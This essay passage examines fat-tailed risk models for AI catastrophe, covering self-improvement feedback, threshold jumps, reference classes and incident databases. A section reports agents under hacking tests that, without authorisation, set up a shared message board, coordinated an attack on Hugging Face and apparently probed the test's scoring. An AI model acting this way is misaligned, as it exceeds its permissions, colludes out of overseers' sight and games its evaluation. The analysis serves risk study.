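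Growiec and Prettner allow extinction to happen at the moment of takeover or later, through a hazard that can change over time. They set utility to zero at death and assume that consumption stays above a subsistence threshold, so utility in life is never negative. With log utility or higher risk aversion, the loss is then finite at any positive discount rate. In an earlier version of the paper, they considered AI that raises growth to 30 per cent a year, with future utility discounted at 3 per cent. Under these assumptions, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to about 1 in 100,000 if relative risk aversion is 2, and up to about 45 per cent if utility is logarithmic.

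The stricter figure depends heavily on the subsistence threshold. Working backwards from the paper's tables gives present consumption of about 47,000 times the threshold, which puts subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. People today would then have 99.998 per cent of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing. With a threshold of 500 dollars a year, the acceptable risk would be about 0.6 per cent, or 500 times as high. The 2026 version explicitly defines consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum, which makes it clear that the multiple needs to be justified.

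Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include damages short of extinction. They ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their example has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology by then can't switch back and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The planner knows each sector's damage in advance, but not whether or when the disaster will happen.

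Her doubt matters because she can learn. If 40 years pass without a disaster, the probability she assigns to one ever happening falls from 20 to 3.3 per cent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the potential damage grows along with the technology.

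In the slower-growing case, the planner starts with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, 78 per cent of sectors should have adopted the technology after 40 years without a disaster. If she were certain that the annual chance would stay at 1 per cent, only about 1 per cent of sectors should have adopted it by then. Adoption therefore starts slowly because it is irreversible, and speeds up later largely because the planner learns from the years without a disaster. The planner is risk-neutral and the damages are bounded, so neither result requires risk aversion or a fat tail. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if the damages were uncertain, any chance of large ones would justify a longer delay, even if the expected damage were low.

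None of these models has an open-ended distribution of damages with an unknown scale. The Australian Treasury lecture says that Jones's result on spending "does not rely on" Weitzman's theorem but points in the same direction. The same is true of Growiec and Prettner's results. A stated probability multiplied by a very large finite loss is enough to produce all of these results. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) lists better tools for working out the policy implications of "fat-tailed catastrophic risks" among the tasks economists still face.

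Such a tool would have to cover people who survive an AI catastrophe in extreme poverty, where the usual utility functions are least reliable. With a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones's 2023 function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the present US average. It equals 6 today and falls to zero, the value of death, at a seventh of present consumption. Jones notes that US living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At a fiftieth of US consumption, his function gives −43, which would mean that life in those nations is far worse than death. This doesn't affect his results, because consumption in his model never falls while people are alive. But Weitzman's theorem depends on how the utility function behaves at even lower consumption. If people die once they fall below subsistence, the loss can't exceed the value of their lives, so the expected loss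 is no longer infinite, however fat the tail is.

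## Whether AI risk has an open-ended scale to be learned

A finite expected loss doesn't settle how probable the worst outcomes are. An unknown scale made long delays far more likely in the commuter's forecast, and it could do the same for severe AI harms, provided AI risk contains something that plays the part of the standard deviation. Weitzman's mechanism needs four things:

1. An unknown quantity multiplies the size of the outcome.
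2. Nothing known in advance puts a firm upper limit on it.
3. Forecasters learn about it from a limited number of observations.
4. Harm keeps growing as the quantity grows.

Weitzman treats eventual warming as roughly the product of the greenhouse gases people emit and a multiplier that resembles climate sensitivity. He sees no reliable limit on the multiplier, and he treats scientific studies as the observations for estimating it. In his model, the logarithm of consumption falls in proportion to warming. He accepts strong prior knowledge that limits total damage as the only legitimate way to avoid the fat-tail problem. For example, if a danger can affect only a small part of what a society owns, the fatness of its tail matters much less.

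AI could be very dangerous without meeting any of these conditions. For example, Jones's fixed annual chance of extinction has no multiplier. But three quantities in AI might meet the conditions: the strength of feedback in AI research, the size of a sudden jump in behaviour, and the harm per unit of capability.

### Feedback as a multiplier

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop. Its central variable, algorithmic efficiency, doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster.

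They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop, here called x, is the product of the return to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose hiring researchers and buying computers for experiments would alone make efficiency grow at a rate b. That growth makes AI more capable, which adds xb to the growth rate, where x is the strength of the loop. The added growth improves AI further and adds x²b, and so on. If x is below 1 and stays constant, the long-run growth rate is b/(1−x), which has the same form as the climate formula 1.2/(1−g). A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. So 1/(1−x) is an unknown multiplier with no upper limit in the formula, and modest uncertainty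 about x gives growth a long upper tail.

The analogy with climate ends there, because a warmer planet eventually settles at a new temperature while algorithms go on improving. Suppose a developer freezes its staff and computers when efficiency is tripling every year. The pace of improvement after that depends on the total elasticity, the percentage by which the pace rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. This elasticity exceeds 1 exactly when x does. The table is based on a constant elasticity.

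| Total elasticity | Efficiency after five years, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 41 |
| 1 | 243 |
| 1.1 | about 2,900 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 4.6 years |

If the elasticity is below 1, progress slows but never stops, while above 1 it speeds up without any new staff or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance to elasticities of 1.2 or more is also giving at least that chance to infinite efficiency within five years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the model no longer describes what would happen, and the outcome depends on whatever limits progress first. She couldn't find those limits by collecting more data on the strength of the loop.

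Several limits are plausible. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and better algorithms don't directly supply more of it, although they do reduce how much each test needs. Some improvements also have little room to continue. Software that runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity can only double its speed. And AI may help with only part of the work. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to produce some of these spurts.

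The loop could also accelerate without having much effect outside the laboratory. The skills that speed up AI research may be narrow ones, useful where a computer can easily check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Algorithmic efficiency could then rise very quickly while AI's broader abilities improved at an ordinary pace. In that case, a higher multiplier would not mean more harm, unless the narrow skills were themselves dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues do expect acceleration to raise the risk from misaligned AI, because people would have less time to put safeguards in place. That is a reason to think faster progress makes harm more likely, but it is little help in estimating how large the harm would be.

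### How strong the feedback is

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends partly on how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates this for several kinds of software. It assumes that the percentage growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where I is research input. In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research input, and this ratio is the return to research. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the amount of research it could do, the loop would accelerate whenever the return exceeded 1.

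| Software | Central estimate of the return | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Four of the five central estimates fit that claim, but those four rest on little data. For chess, the fifth, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of progress, and the range in the table follows from their standard error of 0.15. For each of the other four, they had only the average time that efficiency took to double, so the shape of the distribution comes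 mostly from the prior.

That prior has a fat tail. It gives a 5 per cent chance to returns above 37.5 and more than 2 per cent to returns above 100. One observation brought the 95th percentile for computer vision down from 37.5 to 2.4, so a single data point can remove most of the probability from a tail. Erdil and colleagues warn that with so little data they can't check whether the model itself is right.

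Erdil and colleagues' analysis of productivity in the whole US economy has a tail that comes more purely from ignorance. Their central estimate of the return is 0.245, but they say its standard error "should really be infinite", because the return is a ratio and the data can't rule out a denominator close to zero. Six of the 100 resampled datasets implied that more research slows progress down. When the analysis excludes that possibility, based on uncontroversial prior knowledge, the standard error is 0.056.

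*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 from this work and treats the parameter for diminishing returns as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. If that range is centred on the default and nothing else varies, the return lies between about 0.4 and 4, which includes both fading progress and explosive growth.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength, with humans still doing much of the research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the return to research effort is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself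 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Engineers there reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so x is about 0.56. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

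The conclusion is more fragile than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year for the whole process. The next table varies the efficiency growth and the productivity gain and keeps their other inputs. A twofold productivity gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

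| Annual growth in efficiency | x if AI doubles productivity | x if AI quadruples it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

If the bottom right-hand figure is correct, acceleration has already begun. That figure is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI, another developer, reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. But 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points. If the entire gain came from the last eight, each of those was worth about 19 per cent, above the threshold.

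The estimate is also doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues get the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues tried the same shortcut on the chess engine and got 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from their fuller method. Correcting an error of that size would lower x from 0.56 to about 0.2.

So feedback comes closer to meeting the first three conditions than one might expect. It gives a multiplier, the formula sets no limit on it, and a few poor observations bear on it. But it multiplies the growth of algorithmic efficiency. And its long tail comes from dividing by 1−x, as in the climate case, so the tail would remain even if x had a thin-tailed distribution with a known standard deviation. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would narrow the estimate, including developers' spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. A randomised trial of how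 much a slightly better model speeds up research would be especially useful, because they know least about how research effort responds to capability.

### Sudden jumps

Harm might also have a fat tail if AI systems change abruptly at some threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a control parameter that varies at random. The system is safe and the loss is zero while the parameter stays below a critical value. Once the parameter passes that value, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on the size of the jump. Perrier's theorem is that the chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that losses have a tail like a Pareto distribution's.

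Only part of this follows from the set-up. There is no loss unless the threshold is crossed, so the probability of a large loss can't exceed the probability of a crossing. That limit would be useful to anyone who knew where the threshold was.

The rest depends on the proof's assumption that the jump becomes infinitely large as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. Suppose the loss is 1/d when the parameter is a distance d past the threshold. The loss then exceeds y only if d is less than 1/y. If the parameter has positive probability density at the threshold, the tail is therefore a power law with an exponent of 1, as with the climate feedback formula. The assumption also implies that a system barely past the threshold does unlimited damage while one far past it does little, which is hard to believe of AI.

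Perrier's proof has the inequality the other way round, so that the loss exceeds y whenever the parameter is *more* than a small distance past the threshold, and this distance shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of a loss above y would then approach the probability of crossing the threshold, which would mean an infinite loss at every crossing rather than a Pareto tail.

The worked example drops the assumption. It uses a fold, a standard form in the mathematics of sudden change, in which the jump is proportional to √d, where d is the parameter's distance past the threshold. The jump is therefore tiny just past the threshold, and a large loss requires the parameter to go far beyond it. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to d and has the same kind of tail as the parameter. A normally distributed parameter gives a thin tail, and a Pareto-distributed one gives a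 Pareto tail with the same exponent. If the loss is instead proportional to the jump, the Pareto exponent doubles, which makes the tail thinner. The heavy tail in Perrier's example comes from the assumption that the parameter is heavy-tailed.

The model is not based on AI data, and Perrier leaves open what the parameter measures, suggesting computing power, training data, how agentic a system is or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. The model also fits badly with Weitzman's third condition, because losses below the threshold are always zero, however large the jump beyond it. No number of observations from below the threshold would therefore help anyone learn the size of the jump.

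Some evidence suggests that software can improve in jumps. The Stockfish chess engine improved sharply in 2020, when its programmers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues modeled its progress with a family of random processes that runs from the normal curve to distributions with power-law tails. When they split the data to test their model, they made sure the part used for fitting included the jump. Otherwise, they report, the fitted process was close to the normal case. Seven years of records without a jump would have suggested a thin tail, so the estimate depended on one event. But that event was a jump in a chess program's efficiency, not in harm to people.

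### Harm per unit of capability

The closest counterpart to climate sensitivity would be how much harm a given increase in AI capability brings. It would multiply capability much as climate sensitivity multiplies greenhouse gases, so a large value would mean large harm.

Almost no data bear on how harm grows with AI capability. The closest topic in Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the data is the effect of capability on economic output, for which they find "little direct evidence". They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. These figures concern benefits and come from a period in which capability rose a great deal. By the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tripling of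 algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the capabilities index, but there is no estimate of how much harm seven points add. Recorded incidents and safety tests could inform such an estimate only if small harms and catastrophic ones have the same causes.

Extrapolation would be a problem even with good records. Weitzman complained that almost any damage function can be made to fit the modest losses that economists assume for 2 or 3°C of warming, and that the functions then diverge widely at high temperatures. A further difficulty with AI is that capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the exponential of the capabilities index, and point out that their result for the loop as a whole doesn't depend on that choice. But harm per unit of capability does depend on it, because harm that rises by a constant amount with each point on the index rises by less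 and less with each unit of its exponential.

This also undermines Weitzman's argument for the prior s^(−k). His requirement that units shouldn't matter leads to a power law when changing units multiplies every value by the same constant, as going from minutes to hours does. Replacing an index with its exponential doesn't multiply every value by the same constant, so the requirement no longer implies a power law. A fat-tailed prior for the harm of a unit of capability therefore needs a different justification.

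### Outcomes of a few distinct kinds

Perhaps AI risk has no open-ended scale to learn. On this view, either people keep control of advanced AI and harms remain of a familiar size, or they lose it and the result is extinction or something close. It then makes no sense to ask about a catastrophe ten times as bad. Weitzman himself begins with the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe as a harm that seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it".

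A forecaster who accepts that AI risk has no open-ended scale needs a short list of outcomes with a probability for each. The largest loss on the list is fixed, and when she is unsure of a probability, only its mean affects the forecast. She may still give extinction a high probability, but she can't use Weitzman's argument to justify it, because her ignorance doesn't by itself make worse outcomes more likely.

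The view probably makes too sharp a distinction. People could lose control of some systems and not others, or lose it for a week, and an AI-assisted attack could kill a thousand people or a hundred million. A forecaster could combine the two pictures by reserving some probability for extinction and spreading the rest over a continuous range of lesser harms. Uncertainty about the scale would then fatten the tail of the continuous part, within the limits set by population size, but would have no bearing on the probability reserved for extinction.

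The two pictures make different predictions about events of intermediate size. Suppose someone thinks that an AI event killing more than 10 million people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that death tolls above 1,000 follow a power law with an exponent of 1. She should then expect about 100 events a year that kill more than 1,000 people, a rate that people would have noticed. With an exponent of 0.5 she should expect one a year, and with 0.2 about one every 16 years. If she keeps the 1 per cent estimate, she has to accept that the exponent is very small, that the worst outcomes are of a different kind from the rest, or that the next systems will be so unlike earlier ones that past rates don't apply.

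If harm lies on one continuous scale, the coming years should bring some AI disasters between today's incidents and the worst case in size, and new records should sometimes be many times larger than old ones. If outcomes instead fall into distinct kinds, there should be few disasters of intermediate size. A series of disasters that killed thousands and then tens of thousands would be strong evidence for a continuous scale. A lack of intermediate disasters is weaker evidence for distinct kinds, because even on a continuous scale, with an exponent of 0.2 and the same 1 per cent, there is about a 50 per cent chance that no event would kill more than 1,000 people in ten years.

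## Which observations count as evidence about AI catastrophe

Nobody has recorded a giant asteroid striking the Earth, yet Weitzman gave asteroids a high n. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why this is reasonable in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to giant ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

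The result is precise enough to compare with other dangers. Weitzman estimated that a 1 per cent chance of 20°C of warming within two centuries was roughly 10,000 times the chance of being hit in the same period by an asteroid of a size that arrives once in 100 million years. (His figures give 5,000, which doesn't change his point.) He relied on evolutionary theory to assess modified crops, but he had little comparable data or theory for climate.

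*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of AI catastrophe are based on theoretical arguments and expert judgement rather than past cases. Small AI incidents could increase the sample size only if something connected them to large ones, as physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones.

### What theory can rule out

The argument for giving AI a low k, or weak prior knowledge, is that no theory limits what a more capable system could do. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about forecasts of when such systems will arrive. Several of these forecasts assume that an AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then guess that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far more tenuous than those in asteroid models. The assumptions also don't cover loss of control.

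In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looked at past disasters and found that a cause of global harm usually either starts at a global scale, like a change in climate, or can reach that scale by copying itself, like a pathogen, or by coordinating, like an army. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate. This removes one reason to expect their harms to stay local, though it doesn't show that they will cause a catastrophe.

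Steinhardt's work can also be used to argue for a higher k. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. A pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect. AI systems similarly depend on people to supply their electricity, make their chips and repair their data centres. In a comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader points out that companies routinely make their systems controllable during product development, because customers want products that do what they ask. Governments and companies can also restrict or shut down systems after a warning.

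These limits are real but weaker than the evolutionary argument about crops. Natural selection has already tried countless mutations, whereas nobody has tried even one AI system far more capable than people. AI systems' dependence on people would also stop protecting people if machines came to run the power stations and factories. Steinhardt found that predators that cause extinctions tend to be new to their environment and to have several sources of food, so they survive the loss of any one prey species. A limit that slows harm or makes it less likely doesn't necessarily cap its size.

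AI therefore seems to have a lower k than climate change, where physics gives us the 1.2°C of warming before feedback and a formula for what feedback adds. If so, we have less of both kinds of knowledge about AI than about climate. That would fatten the tail only if AI risk has an open-ended scale that we must learn.

### The dispute over reference classes

A forecaster with no direct data can look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform its probability. A car insurer, for example, might use the drivers in one city. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no such class. Other people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether developers could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They conclude that without a reference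 class or a reliable theory, a probability is only a guess and shouldn't guide public policy.

The choice of reference class can produce almost any estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander notes that perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a base rate of about zero. But about a dozen times, a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped it out, which suggests a rate of about 100 per cent. Climate may have killed off some of those ancestors, so the history behind the second figure is doubtful. Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander argued that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be safe.

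*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to use reference classes. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. For each class, Freitas-Groff took a weighted average of several estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
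| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He calls the AI incident figures "tenuous and poor fit". They also contain an error, because the geometric mean he reports, 0.139 per cent, is higher than the highest estimate.

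Freitas-Groff's estimates for species vary widely with how he defines the class, even though the fossil evidence is the same. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant newcomer. But the other great apes are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, have caused no extinctions, so he also divides by eight great ape species to get 6.25 per cent, and by 450 primate species to get 0.11 per cent.

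The estimates based on inventions have a similar problem. Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys' prior, which gives a chance of 0.5/(n+1) after n harmless cases. The highest estimate in that row corresponds to about 7 cases and the lowest to about 81, presumably because he counts broad categories of invention in one calculation and single inventions in the other. With the more optimistic prior used earlier for 20 quiet periods (a = 0.1, b = 0.9), 81 harmless cases would give 0.12 per cent. The same history can therefore give estimates from 0.12 to 6.3 per cent.

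Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps returning a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his results, the fate of other species is the class that gives the most reason to worry. His reply is a fair defence of using reference classes to locate a disagreement, but the average over classes is not a measurement, because he chose the weights by judgement.

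Steinhardt's historical data are better, because they record deaths. Eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. All were wars, famines or epidemics. For death tolls between 1 and 10 per cent, the frequency falls roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1, so events that kill 10 per cent should come about once in 500 years. Events that kill 0.1 per cent are less than half as common in the records as the power law predicts, either because historians missed some or because the true distribution is closer to a lognormal.

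Extending the power law to disasters that kill everyone would imply an extinction about once in 5,000 years. But Steinhardt reports that, judging from fossils, a species typically lasts about a million years. If humans are at all typical, the extrapolation overstates the chance of extinction by a factor of about 200. So even a curve fitted to centuries of data on large disasters is a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

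Steinhardt uses the historical rate from this curve to estimate about a 5 per cent chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He then adds 10 percentage points for AI. He drew on history to decide which features of AI to worry about, but the size of the addition comes from his own judgement rather than the curve. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the addition but not to the 5 per cent.

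### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy is not a reason to trust their estimate of a rare event's probability when the estimate has no other good basis. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each forecaster receives a different set of questions. They calculate that showing reliably which forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens.

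That number is large mostly because of how the test is designed. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,100 would be enough. A tournament of that size would be large but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. But they could still doubt that a forecaster who did well in it, and so showed skill with other rare events, would be as skilled at forecasting AI catastrophe.

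Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt measures that help even if the risk is negligible. Unreliable estimates alone don't support this conclusion. They also expect restrictions to increase the risk, but another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that those who want to limit people's freedom have to justify it. Someone can accept this principle about the burden of proof without thinking the risk is low. Weitzman, faced with a similar lack of knowledge about climate, put the burden on analysts who leave out the worst outcomes.

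### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI for hacking ability attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had no permission to set up, and about 700 joined the attack.

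Whether such events count as evidence about catastrophe depends on how the two are connected. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is modeled on aviation. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an incident, or an accident if it burns them. Investigators learn from incidents because they understand how a fire can bring down an aircraft. Their work and other safety improvements have helped reduce deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

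The expected number of AI catastrophes from unauthorised access is the number of break-ins times the chance that a break-in turns into a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about the first factor because it shows that agents can enter real systems during a test. A forecaster who had thought this practically impossible should change her mind. But the attack provides very little evidence about the second factor. If there are five break-ins a year, and the chance that one becomes a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the expected number of catastrophes a year is between 1/20 and 1/200,000. Counting the break-ins more accurately would hardly narrow that range.

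The 700 agents shared information and acted together, so for estimating how often such attacks happen, they are closer to one observation than to 700. The estimate should also account for how many comparable tests ended without a break-in, and for the fact that this test asked the agents to hack.

An incident can also be evidence about which general view of AI is right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that advanced agents will be very hard to control, and thinks an attack like this was 90 per cent likely by now if that view is right. If she thinks it was 30 per cent likely on the more reassuring view, the attack should raise her 10 per cent to 25 per cent. If she thinks careless testing made it 80 per cent likely even on the reassuring view, her estimate should rise only to 11 per cent. Two people can therefore both reason correctly and still learn very different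 amounts from the same event.

The damage from a single attack is poor evidence of how severe other attacks could be. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. A similar group of agents with a different aim might have done far more harm, or none.

### The sizes of recorded harms

A statistician fitting a tail to AI harms would want many incidents, with the loss from each measured in deaths or money. Public databases list many incidents, but mostly without the losses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents and labels each by features such as the type of risk and the organisation involved, but not by the size of the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the extent of harm is unavoidable.

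*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses severity ratings for 1,498 incidents from a tracker at MIT, covering ten kinds of harm, including physical injury and loss of privacy. The ratings rank harms by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose each step up the scale is a tenth as common as the one below. If each step means twice the harm, the tail exponent is about 3.3. If it means ten times the harm, the exponent is 1, and if it means 100 times, 0.5. The same ratings are therefore consistent with a tail in which the largest disasters add little to the expected loss and with one in which they account for most of it.

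Errors in the ratings make this worse. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes an automated rating tool whose scores, in preliminary spot checks, differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. If half of those errors put an incident one step too high, and each step is a tenth as common as the one below, the incidents wrongly moved up into the most severe categories would outnumber those correctly placed there.

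The one large power-law fit, in *RiskNet* (2026), measures media attention. *RiskNet* groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident has a heavy tail with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the exponent of the density, as is common in such fits, the tail exponent in the sense used here is 1.53. An embarrassing chatbot reply can attract more reports than a costly fraud, so neither exponent can be used to describe the tail of harm.

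*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits distributions to the severity of errors made by 21 language models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an ordinary exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. A stretched exponential that falls more slowly than an ordinary one would be fat-tailed by Weitzman's criterion if it continued forever. But the severity scale has only eight steps above zero, and the paper rightly makes no claim about the far tail.

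Self-driving cars have a longer record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers incidents from 2014 to 2025, of which 96 per cent were negligible or minor and only three were "Substantial". Weighting the incidents by severity gives weak evidence of an upward trend (p = 0.078). Three serious events are too few to estimate a tail, and the harm a car can cause has physical limits that don't apply to software running on thousands of computers.

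Large sets of records from other fields are less useful as evidence about AI catastrophe than their size suggests. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matches 10,036 of 10,037 recorded cyber incidents to the kinds of loss that AI agents might cause. It uses the incidents to check its list of losses, but deliberately does not estimate how often agents will cause claims. That seems right, because a match in kind is no evidence that losses from agents will be as frequent or as large as the recorded ones.

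The frequency of harm is also hard to estimate. Turning a count of harms into a rate requires dividing it by exposure, such as the number of people who could have received a fraudulent call with a cloned voice. If incidents double while use quadruples, the risk per use halves. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that exposure figures usually have to come from several partial sources. Many harms also never reach a database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies settle many cases out of court and that an agent can fail silently by producing wrong output that looks plausible. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), one of the main databases defines an incident as an event that becomes public. If small harms are more likely than large ones to go unreported, the recorded tail will look fatter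 than the real one. Confidential settlements of large claims would make it look thinner.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as a new field that mainly studies causes and patterns and has done little forecasting so far. Medicine had a similar problem, and Carpenter and colleagues observe that it took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let researchers count drug harms.

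### Why n is smaller than it looks

Most of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT data have little to do with how a catastrophe would happen. If a forecaster ignored this and treated them all as independent draws in Weitzman's model, with k = 1, an outcome ten times the sample scale would be only about five times as probable as if she knew the scale exactly. With 30 observations, it was about three trillion times as probable. She would conclude, absurdly, that a long list of deepfakes and faulty chatbots had all but ruled out a catastrophe.

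The mix of reported incidents keeps changing. MIT's *Incident Timeline* shows that tools for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of them, up sharply since 2022. The share of incidents that someone caused on purpose grew every year from 2021 to 2025. The largest group of the 1,498 incidents, 567, involves malicious actors, and another 314 involve failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. A forecaster worried about losing control of AI would have to start with those 314, most of which involve systems much weaker than the ones she fears.

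Safety tests go out of date in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to the viability of their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later arrive at a deadlier weapon. The result was evidence about the models of the time, and it becomes less relevant with each new generation. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

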